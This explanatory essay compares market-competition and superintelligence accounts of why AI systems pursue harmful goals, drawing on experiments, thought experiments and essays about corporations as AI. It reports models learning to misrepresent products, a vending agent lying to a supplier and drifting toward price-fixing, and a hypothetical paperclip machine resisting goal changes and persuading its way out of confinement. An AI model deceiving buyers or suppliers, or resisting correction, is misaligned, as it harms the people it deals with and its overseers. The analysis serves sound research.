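# Market competition or superintelligence: two accounts of why AI systems might pursue harmful goals

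## Two accounts of why AI might pursue harmful goals

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as negotiating prices, writing sales messages and building software. They can do harm even when nobody who builds or uses them intends it, because the goals they pursue may differ from what people want. There are two broad explanations of how this could happen. The competition account treats AI risk as an extension of existing pressures in markets and institutions. It holds that harmful conduct sometimes gives competitors an advantage, and that AI systems serving them will do whatever gives that advantage. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang presented a popular version of this view in an essay that compared the feared runaway AI to the modern corporation. The superintelligence account holds that highly capable autonomous systems with the wrong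 goals are a distinctive danger, regardless of who builds them or whether they have rivals.

### A salesman and a paperclip machine

An experiment illustrates the competition account. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models (programs that generate text) write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. A model wrote competing pitches for each product, and another language model played twenty shoppers, who chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then retrained the model on the winning pitches. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the shoppers thought of each pitch. Before retraining, the model's pitch for a Garmin sports watch case did not mention the case's material. After the second kind of training, the pitch advertised a "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description does not mention silicone.

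El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but after the second kind of training, Meta's Llama model misrepresented the product in 2.60% of its pitches, up from 2.28%, a relative increase of 14%. The trained model's pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, and human judges preferred them at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

These effects are small. Training added about three deceptive pitches per thousand, and deception is less closely tied to sales than the story suggests. Under the simpler training method, Alibaba's Qwen model went from 0.91% misrepresentation to 1.43%, while its sales hardly changed. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14% rise in deception, but those figures come from different training methods. The experiment does show that a process that rewards only sales can produce false claims that nobody asked for.

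The standard example for the superintelligence account is a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a very capable system's goals, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. The system plans better than any human and can develop technology that no human has. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It also resists every attempt to change its goal, since a version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

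In Bostrom's paperclip example, nobody profits from the harm, and the machine has no competitor to beat and no malice toward people. The encyclopaedia entry *paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that people die as a side effect, because the system consumes resources they need to live. The same entry acknowledges that nobody is likely to build such a system, and that the example uses paperclips because they carry so little emotional weight. The example relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the argument that many other goals would lead to the same seizure of resources. As a thought experiment, it can establish that the danger is coherent, but not how likely it is.

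### The basic terms

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Saying that a machine has a goal need not imply that it has feelings. A system has a goal to the extent that its behaviour keeps steering events towards some outcome when circumstances change.

An optimiser is a system or process that steers outcomes towards whatever scores highest on some measure. In the sales experiment, the optimiser is the loop of pitching, judging and retraining, which sits outside the model. The model may have no aim of selling anything; it has simply learned to write the kind of text that won. In Bostrom's story, the machine is the optimiser. This difference matters for remedies, because a shopkeeper who dislikes the results can change what the loop rewards, while a machine that is itself the optimiser may try to prevent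 such a change.

People usually give an optimiser a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, because they cannot measure the thing itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the example of social media companies, which can judge their recommendation systems by how long people stay on the platform. Time spent is easy to count but only loosely related to whether people are better off. A clearer example is *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business. A model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its bank balance on the last day, not on whether it was honest with suppliers.

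Part of the problem with proxies is that they often work well for a while. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of systems that learn from rewards, optimizing a proxy should improve performance on the true objective at first. Past some point the two are no longer correlated, and further optimization makes performance on the true objective worse. A sales pitch could follow that path, becoming clearer, then more vivid, and then false, for example by claiming that a product contains silicone when it doesn't.

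Misalignment is a difference between what a system aims at and what the people it serves or affects want. Because this definition includes the people a system affects, the AI salesman is misaligned with the buyer even though it suits its owner quite well. The paperclip machine is misaligned with everyone, including its builders.

An externality is a cost of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. El and Zou note that the public typically bears the costs of deceptive marketing, while the organisation that deploys the system may bear them only if it is found legally liable. The buyer of the watch case is a party to the sale, so their loss is the result of ordinary deception, not an externality. The externality falls on honest sellers who lose business and on later shoppers who can no longer trust product descriptions.

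A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy. Bostrom's similar definition names scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

### Indifferent to values, or free of control

The phrase "unconstrained by human values" can mean two separate things: that a system is indifferent to what people value, or that people cannot stop or correct it.

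When Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in the simulated vending market, the model showed indifference without escaping control. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It later moved towards similar coordination anyway, proposing to split up products or set price floors. The testers owned the simulation and could have ended it at any moment.

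Bostrom's remedy would produce the reverse combination, a system that cares about people but answers to none of them. He doubts that confinement would hold, since a superintelligence that could communicate only by text might persuade its keepers to release it. He therefore wants its top goal to be philanthropic. The paperclip machine is the worst case because it neither cares about people nor answers to them.

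Most writers on the subject use "control" to mean control of the AI, but Chin and colleagues use it to mean the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose this kind of control, for example over the food supply or the quality of the things they buy, without any machine gaining it. If the automated ordering systems of several supermarkets interact badly and the shelves stay empty, a town has lost control of its food supply. Chin and colleagues conclude that this can happen with systems far below superintelligence, and that the potential for it has existed for a long time. Their definition favours the competition account because it counts as loss of control many events that would be malfunctions under the superintelligence account.

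### Three senses of "more"

Someone who calls either markets or superintelligence the greater source of harmful AI goals may mean that it produces such goals more often, that the results are worse, or that the goals are harder to correct. Markets could be the greater source in one of these senses and superintelligence in another.

If a retailer sent out a million pitches written by the trained Llama model, about 26,000 would misrepresent the product at the rates El and Zou measured, some 3,200 more than before the training. If each extra misrepresentation cost a buyer $20, the added damage would be $64,000. Customers could demand refunds, a regulator could step in, and the retailer could retrain the model. Competition would cause harm more often, but the superintelligence catastrophe Bostrom describes, which could happen at most once, would be more severe and would leave nobody to correct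 it.

Severe harms are not always the hardest to correct. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and "existential" for those that allow none. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, and Europe recovered. Harms can also be hard to correct without being severe at any one point. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they are replaced step by step in the economy, culture and the state. No single step need hurt much, yet each could make the next harder to reverse. If these researchers are right, competition could also be the source of the less correctable harm, and the retailer is a misleading example. Chin and colleagues credit Charlotte Stix and her co-authors with a similar distinction between the severity of a loss of control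 and its persistence.

Frequency is the easiest of the three to document but perhaps the least informative. Grey and Segerie cite more than 1,000 entries in a public database of AI incidents, but the harms they list include car crashes, biased lending and leaked personal data. Most of these can happen without an AI system pursuing a harmful goal.

The experts disagree about whether failures can be corrected. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what current technology can do. They differ on how fast AI will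 become more capable and on whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have before. Yampolskiy argues, in effect, that people could not recover from an existential failure. A podcast is a narrow sample, and the study covered only what the speakers expressed, but the finding suggests that evidence could narrow this disagreement in a way it could not if the two men held different values.

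### Rivals and ability

Two questions sort most of the scenarios in the debate: whether the AI system has rivals, and how capable it is.

| | Roughly human-level ability, or less | Far superhuman ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals** | AI salesmen and trading agents that deceive because deception pays; the early stages of gradual disempowerment | Several superintelligences that contend for resources, customers or military advantage |
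| **No rivals** | A monopoly's or a ministry's system that games its proxy; a vending agent that lies to suppliers although it has the market to itself | The paperclip machine, or any first superintelligence that nobody can check |

The competition account applies to the top row and the superintelligence account to the right-hand column, so both apply to the top right cell. Competing superintelligences would be dangerous for the reasons Bostrom gives and would also face every pressure that the AI salesman faces. A person can therefore accept both accounts without contradiction. The disagreement is over how much each one explains, and whether rivalry between superintelligences would make things worse or keep any one of them in check.

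Neither account obviously explains the bottom left cell, which does contain cases. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers both games in which models competed and runs in which each model had the market to itself. In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but falsely told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Defenders of the competition account can answer that a model told to make as much money as possible is under market pressure even without a rival. That is a fair answer, though it stretches "competition" to cover any pursuit of profit. It also doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra, which earned more than any other model on the test, never lied.

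The grid covers the AI system's rivals, but developers have rivals too. Grey and Segerie treat competition between developers as an amplifier rather than a separate cause, because companies racing each other are under pressure to release systems before testing them adequately. A lone superintelligence with a flawed goal belongs in the bottom right cell even if its developers got the goal wrong because they were in a hurry. In that case, competition would have led to the mistake, and the mistake would have killed everyone because the system was superintelligent.

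The columns are also a simplification, since ability is not a single quantity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published threat models, includes Anthony Aguirre's view that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system could be far superhuman on one of these and mediocre on another.

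### AI in December 2026

Present systems are of this mixed kind, and they fall mostly in the left-hand column. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a full day or longer. They are much worse at making money from a business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let three of the strongest public models found and run fifteen real businesses, which made twelve sales between them. Every business lost money, and the model that lost least sold nothing, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Still, the same generation of models is helping to build its successors.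 *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the acceleration of AI research among the main news of one week in November, alongside the finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Weeks later, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic put off training its next frontier model until January. It also asked the US Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. Bostrom's machine was hypothetical in 2003, but people who now argue over the two accounts can test their claims on systems that companies already sell, and a wrong answer would affect what those companies do next month.

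## Whether corporations are already misaligned superintelligences

Large companies pursue goals that only partly match what people want, and they can do things that no individual could. Some supporters of the competition account conclude that corporations are misaligned superintelligences and that people have lived with them for centuries. If they are right, history already shows roughly how such systems behave and how far governments can restrain them.

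The idea is older than the current wave of AI. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. They store knowledge in files and in employees' heads, make plans, and act through contracts and purchases. He also argued that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. He was more concerned that corporations would subjugate people, though he did not think this was inevitable.

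### Chiang's argument, step by step

In 2017 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, described an imaginary AI with the job of picking strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more of them, it might decide to destroy civilisation and cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, asked why so many technologists find this plausible when it sounds absurd to most people. His answer has six steps:

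1. The AI in such scenarios pursues one goal and ignores the side effects.
2. Technology companies already do this. They try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and end up with a monopoly.
3. Both lack "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. The people who run companies have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.
4. Both lack external controls. Governments barely regulate the internet, and the imaginary AI has no usable off switch.
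5. The idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could take almost any form with equal justification, such as a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on obscure theorems.
6. So when technologists imagine a strawberry maximiser in particular, they are unconsciously describing their own industry.

Chiang thinks the fears of AI voiced by technology companies are probably genuine but do not reflect a real threat. He rejects the theory that the companies spread these fears to distract the public from their own conduct, partly because Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had as much to gain from such a distraction as anyone and was quite complacent about AI. Chiang worried instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and proposed only that companies rethink how they practise capitalism, without giving it up.

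The second step is too strong as a description of companies in general. Kuipers reviewed the American case law on whether a company must put profit first. A Michigan court held in 1919 that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and in 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified-ads site, for protecting the company's culture at a shareholder's expense. But in a 1985 takeover case, Delaware's highest court let a board consider the effects on employees, customers and the community. A year later it held that a board may no longer consider these other interests once the sale of the company is inevitable. Kuipers concluded that a company may lawfully pursue other values as long as it can justify them by the shareholders' long-term interest. Companies therefore vary in how single-minded they are, and they have a latitude that a strawberry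 maximiser would lack.

The third step treats knowing about harm and caring about it as the same thing. Asking whether a plan is a good idea only helps if whoever asks has some standard besides the goal. A strawberry maximiser that stopped to reflect would ask whether more fields mean more strawberries, and would go ahead because they do. Chiang's own account of companies supports this distinction, since their managers can see the harm but have little reason to act on it.

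Chiang's argument depends mostly on the fifth step. If every form of superintelligence is equally likely, then the popularity of one frightening form needs a psychological explanation, and Chiang offers one. But the forms are equally likely only if instrumental convergence is false. Even the superintelligent mathematician could prove more theorems with more computers, and would prove none if somebody switched it off. This reasoning may be wrong, but Chiang does not address it.

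### Slow AI

In the same month as Chiang's essay, another science-fiction writer, Charles Stross, gave a keynote at a hacker congress in Leipzig. In the published text, *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), he called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year the British government set up a public register of companies.

Stross supplies a mechanism that Chiang's essay lacks. A company must bring in revenue, whether it makes electric cars, beer or life insurance policies. Otherwise it will go bust or a larger company will take it over. Revenue is therefore an instrumental goal, like the resources that Bostrom's paperclip machine needs. Companies usually get it by selling what they set out to sell, but sometimes they find it easier to change the rules of the market in their favour.

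Stross's main example is the car. Car makers, together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, form a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. But he also credits regulators with making cars safer. Turn signals and brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the 1970s. Cars have all of these now because governments required them.

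Stross says regulation fails in two ways. Industries capture their regulators, because the people who understand a complex industry well enough to regulate it mostly come from that industry and often go on helping it. Regulation also lags behind the industries it covers. In 2011, the European Union told websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, but sites already had other ways to track people. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service about eight years after the company was founded, when it had already spread across the world.

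Stross dismisses the idea of runaway machine intelligence as a religion in disguise. Yet he concedes that legal checks would work even worse against true AIs than against corporations, because the AIs would change too fast for the law to follow. If societies have coped with corporations partly because corporations are slow, that experience is weaker evidence that they could cope with fast-changing AIs. He also grants that real companies, unlike the paperclip machine, have several aims at once, including the personal wishes of whoever is in charge.

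Boing Boing (2017) presented Stross and Chiang as both arguing that business leaders project their fear of their own companies onto computers. Stross's text has only a brief jab at Musk along those lines. Most of it uses the history of companies to predict what AI will do, and that argument doesn't depend on the claim about projection.

### Two claims that come apart

Chiang claims in his essay that capitalism is dangerous and that superintelligence is not. A person can accept either claim without the other, and critics of capitalism now openly disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

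The sociologist Nick Couldry accepts the first claim and rejects the second. His essay *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, begins with David Robinson, OpenAI's safety officer, and Jacob Coxon, a developer at Anthropic, who both resigned over risks to human survival. Couldry writes that their fears "were not hype". He takes the technical case for those fears from a September blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of making themselves more capable. He also reported that OpenAI was losing its ability to check a model's aims by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Even so, Pachocki proposed only to pace recursive self-improvement, which he called the only way to stay at the frontier.

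Couldry sees this as a symptom of capitalism. He argues that misalignment with human life is inevitable when people develop extremely powerful computation almost entirely for economic ends.

His evidence supports part of that diagnosis. Competition is a good explanation of why a company would carry on after its chief scientist had described such problems, but a poor explanation of the problems themselves, since a public laboratory with no shareholders would also struggle to check a model whose written reasoning no longer showed what it was doing. Couldry's definition of economic ends is also broad, including national economic competition and "abstract efficiency" as well as profit. A state-owned project could fit it, so his argument is partly about capitalism and partly about any institution that values power and output above everything else.

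In another Jacobin article, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour treats talk of extinction as a fantasy that distracts from present damage. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published there a day later, argues that the Left must not ignore the danger and should meet it with organised labour and state regulation. Both writers are socialists, so their disagreement cannot come from their view of capitalism.

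Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, argue that discussions of what AI might do should separate the technology from the social system around it. They hold that gaps in old political and economic systems are the main influence on how people develop and use AI. Even if this claim about causes is true, superintelligence could still be extremely dangerous, just as a badly built dam could still cause a severe flood if commercial pressure explained why the company built it badly.

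### What a likeness can prove

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts the likeness between corporations and future superintelligences and extends it to other non-human optimisers. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability. He expects both corporations and superintelligences to have information about human values that they do not act on. For example, Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

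Alexander objects to Chiang's conclusion. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because both would use the same kind of reaction, but nobody would infer that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. A similar mechanism doesn't show that either thing is impossible or harmless. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since stars show that fusion works, and companies that do harm for money show that a process with a narrow goal can hurt people without malice.

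Alexander is also wary of explaining a belief as projection. He describes a patient who says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she must hate them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Resemblances are also easy to find. Alexander suggests, as a joke, that Einstein thought of stars that swallow everything around them because star physicists swallow the university's money. The history doesn't fit the projection explanation either. Bostrom, at Oxford, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory, and scientists such as Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did.

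Several readers replied that Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also says that fears about AI don't reflect a real threat, and he should support that claim with an argument.

Alexander's reply shows that the resemblance between corporations and superintelligence cannot make superintelligence safe, but it gives almost no reason to think superintelligence is dangerous. He told a commenter that he would answer Chiang's argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one. Explaining why people hold a belief can reasonably lower confidence in it if they have no other grounds for it. Whether people who fear superintelligence have other grounds depends again on instrumental convergence and on how capable AI systems can become.

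### The likeness, property by property

Yudkowsky's own answer, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, is to ask which properties of a superintelligence a corporation really has.

A company can work faster than one person when the work can be divided. A thousand clerks can check a thousand invoices in the time one clerk takes to check one. But extra staff do not speed up a negotiation, because each offer depends on the last reply. On serial work like this, a company is no faster than its people, and it is often slower because they have to consult one another. Software could be faster than people at both kinds of work.

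Yudkowsky thinks that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because different people can work on different parts, but strategy seems much harder to divide. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World", a large team of opponents who chose their moves together. Yudkowsky also imagines a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010. It could have picked out its best player, but it would not have played much better than that person.

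A company cannot improve itself by redesigning the brains that do its thinking. Yudkowsky notes that very few companies have even set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass managers. This part of the comparison no longer fits AI developers as well, because they can redesign the models that do a growing share of their work. Pachocki's worry about recursive self-improvement concerns these companies.

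A copy of an AI system would start with everything the original knew, whereas a new employee has to learn the job by talking to colleagues and brings private interests. Yudkowsky assumes that copies of a paperclip maximiser would also cooperate perfectly because they would share the same goal. Today's models may not have goals stable enough for that.

Companies seldom pursue profit as consistently as the strawberry machine pursues strawberries, because the people in them can refuse to go along. Even tobacco companies, which have treated the public with great callousness, are made up of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Staff also have their own interests. If they arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive, they would risk prison while shareholders got much of the benefit.

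**Rivals of equal strength.** A company has to deal with other companies, alliances of companies, governments and public opinion, all of which depend on human brains working at human speed. A superintelligence might not face rivals as strong as itself. Yudkowsky considers an AI project that is two months ahead of the next. If its system thought a hundred times faster than people do, it could do more than sixteen years of thinking in those two months and might become strong enough to ignore everyone else. This last difference depends on a sudden jump in ability. If several systems advanced together, each would face rivals about as strong as itself, as companies do now.

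Yudkowsky singles out two errors. One is to argue that superintelligence is no more dangerous than corporations because corporations are a precedent for it. The other is to call corporations "the real danger" without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. Both criticisms are fair, but his list of differences also works against his own side, because the more ways a superintelligence would differ from a company, the less we can learn from corporate misconduct about how it would behave.

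### How much a company gains from more people

The claim about strategy can be made more exact with a toy model from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Suppose that the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of ideas then score between 80 and 120. A company asks *n* employees for one idea each and uses the best. The average quality of the idea it uses is

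100 + 20 × e(n),

where e(n) is the expected value of the largest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people, e(2) is 1 divided by the square root of π, or about 0.56, so the company's idea scores 111 on average.

Miles points out that the model overestimates companies in two ways. It assumes that colleagues think independently, when they often have similar training and make similar mistakes. It also assumes that the boss can always tell which idea is best. If any two employees' ideas have a correlation of *c*, the gain over 100 is multiplied by √(1 − c). If the boss's scores have a correlation of *r* with true quality, the gain is multiplied by *r*. The last two columns of the table set each correlation to one half in turn.

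| Number of people | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Similar ideas, perfect judge | Independent ideas, fallible judge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 149 |

Even in the most favourable column, a company of a thousand people is superhuman only in a limited sense. One employee working alone would match its typical result about once in 1,700 attempts. Going from a hundred people to a thousand adds fifteen points to the score, and asking all eight billion people on earth would raise it to only about 228.

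Raising the quality of the average idea is far more effective than adding people. If an AI system's ideas had a mean quality of 130 and the same spread, the best of a hundred would reach 180. A human company could match that only with nearly 19,000 employees who all thought independently and a manager who never misjudged an idea.

Managers' fallible judgement matters more than it may seem. If a manager's judgement is only half correlated with the truth, choosing from a thousand ideas is worth about as much as choosing from a dozen with perfect judgement. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game helped it win but looked like a mistake to expert commentators. A committee of strong players would probably have rejected it. Similarly, a company will rarely use an idea that its managers cannot recognise as good, even though it can use ideas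 they would never have thought of.

But the model leaves out most of what makes organisations useful. Companies also test ideas, combine them and build on earlier ones, and the market sometimes shows that a manager was wrong to reject one. No single person could have designed a modern jet engine from scratch, however lucky the draw. So the table is a better guide to a company's strategy in a crisis than to what its engineers can achieve over thirty years.

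### An argument that proves too much

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies forecasts and arguments about AI, uses corporations in a different way. She does not say that they are the real danger. In a long list of objections, most of them about AI systems themselves, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity and then swaps the word "corporation" into it. The result runs roughly as follows:

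1. Corporations are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable.
2. Their goals are likely to be disastrous. Human values are hard to specify, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goal. A goal such as maximum revenue is useful for a time but ruinous once the corporation has enough power.
3. Corporations have more ability than individual people, so they will take control of the future, either suddenly or by piling up resources.

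Applied to corporations, the argument would imply that they will probably bring about a future as bad as an empty universe, which hardly anyone believes. Grace observes that corporations do cause harm and seek power, but that people can keep the problems more or less under control and are broadly glad to have companies around. Since similar premises lead to a false conclusion about corporations, the argument must be missing something.

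She anticipates the obvious reply that corporations consist of humans, or are not smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. If so, she says, the original argument should include those points, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

One way to meet the objection is to do what she asks. A company has no clear route to becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity. It employs a tiny share of the world's people, they only partly share its aims, and they get harder to coordinate as their number grows. But AI developers have strong incentives to keep making more capable systems. The argument then has to show that ability will keep rising until some system could overpower everyone else, rather than that a slightly superhuman AI would be deadly.

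This repairs the argument but makes it depend on how fast AI improves relative to its opponents. The ability a system needs to overpower humanity can rise, because people will learn from earlier systems and may have other AI systems on their side. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers. A single soldier today has far more firepower than any of them, yet no soldier can conquer a country alone, since everyone else's weapons have improved too. The repaired argument therefore needs a reason to think that AI will improve faster than its opponents or face less opposition. Very rapid self-improvement would be such a reason, and so would a tendency for AI systems to side with one another.

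Another reply is that the record of human organisations may be less reassuring than Grace suggests. The most powerful organisations are governments, and they have built nuclear arsenals, come close to using them, and caused some of history's worst disasters. Companies might own such weapons too if governments allowed it. On this view, companies look manageable partly because governments are strong enough to control them. The record of governments is also somewhat reassuring, since none has ruled the whole world or lasted for ever.

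One can also accept part of the parody and hold that economic pressure might lead to a terrible outcome in the long run, but so slowly that AI becomes dangerous first. Someone with this view agrees with the competition account about where markets are heading but considers AI the more urgent problem.

Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely. Her parody shows that misaligned goals and abilities greater than an individual human's are not enough for catastrophe, though it does not refute the superintelligence account. The extra danger from AI has to come from much greater ability, greater coherence or the absence of human members. A company can replace all its human members with AI that is nowhere near superintelligent.

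### Companies without staff

In 2012, Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no humans in it, not even shareholders, and noted that a company that valued people only for their output might well work towards becoming one. When Stross delivered his talk *Dude you broke the Future*, he added a remark that is not in the published text: a company keeps each employee only as long as that person does the job more efficiently than software.

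The restraint most at risk is people's refusal to take part. Coxon and Robinson could resign, and their resignations made headlines. A harmful plan that needs many people gives many people the chance to object. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting the plan, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 13% if the plan involves 200 people, and about 95% if it involves five people and a great deal of software.

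Software can refuse too. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never lied in Andon Labs' vending test. But two hundred copies of one model, with the same training and the same facts, will tend to refuse together or comply together, so the company's last internal check may depend on one decision by the model's developer. In a passage quoted in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), Chiang argued that even a perfectly obedient AI could do great harm, because most companies will prefer an AI that puts shareholder value first to one that holds to its designer's principles. He may have underestimated the demand for honest models, since a company also has reasons not to want an agent that might lie to its own managers or get it sued.

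Personal liability weakens as well, though less completely. The threat of prison or disgrace will still work on directors as long as they are human, but AI changes how much they know and how easily they can deny it. In *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023), Chiang compared AI to the management consultants whom bosses hire so that they can blame unpopular decisions on independent advice. Companies were already claiming that they had only followed "the algorithm", even though they had commissioned it themselves. A legislature could remove this excuse by making companies liable for their software as they are for their employees.

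Companies would also act faster. It took about eight years to get a ruling on Uber, a company run by people. If software set a company's prices, wrote its contracts and changed its methods every night, a regulator working at the same pace as before would fall further behind. And once managers no longer had to approve each idea, a company could act on plans like AlphaGo's strange move. That would sometimes make it much better at its business, but nobody inside it could tell beforehand whether a strange plan was brilliant or harmful.

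External restraints on a company depend less on who works there. A company run by AI with no employees still needs customers, suppliers, electricity and a bank account, and its competitors and government can use AI too. A court can freeze its assets as easily as any other company's. To escape that kind of control, the AI would have to outmanoeuvre the court, the bank and the police, which takes far more ability than replacing the staff.

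## How competition can reward harmful behaviour in AI systems

Customers and competitors can restrain a company that has replaced its staff with software, but they can also push it towards harm. Supporters of the competition account argue roughly as follows:

1. Buyers, voters and users reward what they can see, such as a persuasive sales pitch. What they can see is only a proxy for what they want.
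2. Some harm costs the seller nothing, because it falls on other people or because the buyer discovers it too late.
3. Causing such harm can improve the seller's score on the proxy. A seller that refuses then loses customers to one that doesn't.
4. Sellers keep whichever version of their AI system wins and adjust it again. After many rounds they have tuned it towards harm that nobody chose.

A seller who hates lying may still have to choose between copying a dishonest rival and closing down, so the argument doesn't depend on sellers being greedy. But it holds only where harmful behaviour helps to win customers, and we need evidence to know how often that happens.

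### How a useful proxy becomes harmful

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the idea that a proxy eventually does damage. In its model, a person gives a robot a task. The person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The robot's goal includes only *J* of these features, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

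They proved that the person's welfare must eventually fall below any level one cares to name, provided two conditions hold:

- A large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every number *u*, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Diminishing returns ensure this in simple cases.
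- At least one feature missing from the goal can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches for improvements. Once it has used up the spare resources, it can get more of one feature only by taking from another, and it has no reason to protect the features its goal leaves out. If the compactness condition fails, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete goal for ever while welfare kept returning to an acceptable level.

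Suppose, for example, that welfare from a product is ln(quality) + ln(honesty), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The seller has a budget of 10 to divide between the two, and buyers reward only quality.

| Quality (the proxy) | Honesty | Welfare |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

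Raising quality from 2 to 5 increases welfare from 2.77 to 3.22. Raising it further to 9 lowers welfare to 2.20, and welfare falls without limit as honesty approaches zero. The proxy rises throughout, so a seller who watches only the proxy can't tell when welfare starts to fall.

The example also shows why minimum standards help. If a law kept honesty at 3 or more, the seller would stop at a quality of 7 and welfare would be 3.04. Any minimum between 2 and 8 would leave people better off than at the start.

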